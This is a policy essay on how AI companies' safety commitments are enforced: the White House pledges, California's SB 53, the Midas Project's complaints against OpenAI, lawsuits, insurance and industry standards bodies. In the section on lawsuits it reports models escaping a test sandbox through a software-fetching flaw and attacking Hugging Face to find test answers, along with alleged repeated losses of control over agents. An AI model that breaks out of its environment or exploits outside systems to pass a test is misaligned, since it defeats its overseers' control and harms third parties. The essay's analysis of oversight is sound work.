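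Later research suggests that both sides are partly right. A Norwegian trial introduced the checklist to surgical departments in two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the overall fall in deaths was not statistically significant. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme with training and coaching. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose slightly, though hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may be better run anyway. Still, the checklist probably saves lives when teams use it properly, and Ontario's rule mainly made teams report that they had used it properly.

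AI rules could easily have the same result. If a law requires a risk assessment before release, a company can comply by writing one after it has fixed the launch date. The companies that agreed with the White House to hire safety auditors by 31 December can all meet that deadline without changing any of their products. A regulator would learn more by asking how many days the testers had, how many serious faults they found and how often a fault delayed a launch. Companies could falsify those figures too, but inventing a delayed launch is harder than completing a required form.

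### Promises that someone can check

Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on the commitments they made to the White House in 2023, recommend three changes to such commitments. Each commitment should precisely define its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should apply only to relevant companies, so that a firm without its own models isn't asked to commit to protecting them. The public should also be able to verify whether companies kept it, for example through a report six months later on what each company did.

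The 2023 commitments were vague even about which models they covered. Wang and colleagues quote the July version, which applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". On a literal reading, the commitments would not cover a new model exactly as powerful as GPT-4. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

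Few companies had published any evidence that they were fulfilling their promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. A more precise promise might state that the head of the team can delay any launch by up to 30 days, and that the company will publish each year how often this happened. An outsider could then tell whether the company had kept its word.

Companies write or negotiate their own promises, which weakens this remedy. The pledge to pause at a danger threshold was among the most precise any of them made, and four companies have since weakened or voided theirs. A precise promise is easier to check, so a company that doubts it can keep one has more reason to refuse it or delete it later. Wang and colleagues say a set of 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made without consent adopted some of their recommendations, but nobody seems to have measured whether companies kept those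 promises any better.

### OpenAI and California's law

California's SB 53 deals with part of this problem by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law more than once.

The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said it was the first to reach the company's "high" category for cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that this one couldn't. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune.

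In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy the law. It lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control (being unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model). It sets out three tiers of danger for each kind except manipulation, where the company calls its approach exploratory.

The second accusation came in September, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and none of their system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI instead reported results under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no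 category for loss of control.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that the older policy was the foundation of its approach and that the newer one explained how its practices fit the legal requirements.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence on the tiers, because its framework commits it to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The company may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. The complaint about loss of control is harder to answer, because SB 53 itself requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and counts a model that escapes its developer's control among those risks. OpenAI could reply that the alignment tests it publishes address the same risk under another name.

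California doesn't appear to have announced any penalty over the missing tiers. Any fine would be small. With a maximum of $1 million per violation, fines for three violations would total no more than $3 million, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

The law has clearly changed what OpenAI publishes. OpenAI wrote the new framework to meet legal requirements, and the Midas Project could make its case only because it had a public document to compare with the system cards. There is much less evidence that the law has changed how OpenAI tests its models. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies choose their own rules and that the law only requires them to follow them. This rewards vague drafting, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to do something "where appropriate". A regulator could avoid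 this by requiring every framework to include certain minimum commitments, such as publishing a rating for each risk before release.

### Lawsuits and insurance

SB 53 was also little help after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. The models escaped the test environment through a flaw in a service that fetched software, then targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that companies have to tell the state about an incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

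The following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has just had an accident may sincerely want better rules, and it may also want its rivals to bear the same costs.

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under much older laws, for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous, misled the public about its precautions and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face, and that the company has admitted losing control of its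 agents more than 80 times during testing.

These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson has a point, since other labs' models have also broken into outside systems during tests. But a court could still order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which would go much further than a fine under SB 53.

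Lawsuits can lead companies to add safeguards quickly. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company announced parental controls within days and released them about a month later. The case also drew worldwide press coverage, which may have mattered as much as the legal risk. Lawsuits don't always change an industry, though. A costly verdict against one table saw manufacturer didn't lead the others to adopt SawStop's brake.

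Liability works worst for the largest harms. A company can't pay more than it owns, so if it has $500 billion and might cause $5 trillion of damage, liability gives it reason to worry about only a tenth of the harm. It may also be very hard to prove which model helped an attacker, or what a reasonable developer would have done.

Insurance could encourage companies to adopt safeguards before an accident happens. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it until it improves. But insurers need data on past losses to set their prices, and there is little for advanced AI. Some have preferred to avoid the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude claims about generative AI from general liability cover by using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. An exclusion gives the developer some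 incentive to be careful, because it bears the whole cost of an accident, but no insurer then inspects its safeguards beforehand. There seems to be no good evidence yet that insurance has led a frontier developer to adopt a safeguard.

### An industry standards body

In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relays a CNN report that traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

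FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects brokers and punishes those who break the rules. It can do this because nearly every broker who deals with the public has to join and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker whom FINRA expels usually has to leave the business. An AI body without legal backing couldn't force a developer out in the same way, because the developer could resign and keep selling its models.

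Self-regulation without penalties has a poor record. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow a common code on safety and the environment. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than similar companies outside the programme. At the time, nobody outside the industry checked the members, and the programme had no real way to punish them.

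Nuclear power is the more hopeful precedent. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect and rate each plant, and it has presented the ratings to the industry's chief executives as a group, an uncomfortable form of audit and feedback. Ratings also affect a plant's insurance premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell steeply over the next fifteen years or so, though the government was also tightening its rules. The companies had an unusually strong reason to police each other, because another accident anywhere might have closed all their plants.

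AI companies may be starting to feel something similar after the break-ins of 2026, but they compete for customers much more directly than regional power companies did. They already have one joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Its report on outside testing says members use such tests "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), which leaves the decision to each company.

Other proposals would give testers more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for outside teams with "employee-like access" to check whether companies keep their commitments. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the House of Representatives that would make developers bring evaluators into their development process. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party audits of companies' safety and security practices. Its framework includes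 access to confidential information, continuous monitoring and graded levels of assurance, so that customers could tell a brief check from a thorough one.

Better access for outside testers would solve only part of the problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards for measurement, ways to tell the people affected when a model fails, and a requirement to fix the fault. The requirement to fix faults matters most, because companies already receive plenty of findings. A standards body would be much more useful if its members had to give it the power to delay a release, and if they remained bound by that rule after leaving. Only a government can bind companies that leave.
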